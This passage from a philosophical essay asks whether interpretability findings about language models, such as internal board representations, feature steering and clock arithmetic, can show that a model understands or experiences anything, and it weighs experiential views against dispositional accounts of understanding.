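Suppose someone plays a game with the same rules as Othello, but with hats on a grid of pegs, and records the moves in the same notation. A model trained on those records could have the same weights as the one trained on Othello. Researchers would find the same internal board, and altering it would have the same effects. So the experiments show that the model keeps track of something with the structure of an Othello position, but not whether its states are about discs, hats or only the moves in the transcripts. Settling that requires a theory of content, such as one based on training history, and developing such a theory takes philosophy as much as experiment.

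We can learn even less about experience from these experiments. They show what a state does, and two people can agree about this while disagreeing over whether the state feels like anything. Asking the model wouldn't help. Researchers made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as a bridge by amplifying one feature, and a similar change might make a model report a sudden flash of comprehension.

### Understanding and experience

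Some philosophers think that an account based on internal organisation leaves out the most important part of understanding, which is conscious experience. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson compares Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but only Jacques has the experience of understanding them. David Bourget went further in 2017, arguing that someone who has never seen colour can believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping that proposition, and that grasping a proposition consists in being conscious of it in the right way. On a view like his, a discovery about a model's features could show that it grasped an instruction only if it also showed that the model was conscious.

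Strawson's case shows that understanding often comes with an experience, but not that understanding consists in that experience. As Peirce noted, people can feel they have mastered something without fully grasping it. Clear cases of understanding without experience are harder to find, though a clerk who is fast asleep still understands the word "archive". A defender of the experiential view can reply that the clerk would have the right experience if he woke up and heard the word. But this makes understanding a disposition to have experiences, and we can then ask why it shouldn't be a disposition to handle files correctly. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also denies that language understanding requires consciousness.

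Bourget's example is most persuasive for concepts like red, which Peirce contrasted with the intellectual concepts that his maxim covers. It is much less clear what experience a person would need to grasp "archive". Two clerks might have different images and feelings when they read the employee's instruction, or hardly any, and we would still judge their understanding by what they could do and explain. Someone who claims that every concept requires experience has to say which experience each one requires, or explain why any experience would do.

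### Internal evidence for a dispositional account

Someone who identifies understanding with dispositions can still take account of what happens inside a model, because we often learn about a thing's dispositions by looking inside it. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge can predict that it would collapse under a heavy lorry without sending one across. Similarly, researchers who found that the network for clock arithmetic was adding angles had a reason to expect correct answers to sums they had never tried.

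Internal evidence could be especially useful for rare cases, such as letters that mention a report only on the last page. Suppose researchers found a feature in the archiving model that was active for reports the auditors needed, and showed that switching it off made the model archive those reports. They could then check whether the last page of a letter affected the feature as much as the other pages did. If the last page had no effect, they could predict the mistake with the inventory report before it happened.

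They would still have to test the prediction, because another mechanism might override the feature, as happened with the arguments about apples. The tools for finding features are also imperfect, and Beckmann and Queloz mention features that failed to generalise beyond the data researchers used to find them.

Someone with a dispositional account can therefore accept all of this evidence, as long as they treat the internal structure as a cause of the dispositions and a guide to them. Titus gives the structure a larger role, since on her criterion two systems could act alike in every possible situation but differ in whether they understood. Block's machine isn't quite an example, because it would have no responses after the hour was over, but we could imagine a larger table that covered every conversation a person could have in a lifetime. Someone with a purely dispositional account would have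 to accept that this table understood, or find a relevant difference in what it would do. Peirce's requirement of repetition would exclude the table, but only because of its past, just as it excludes the person who wakes up with all the right tendencies.
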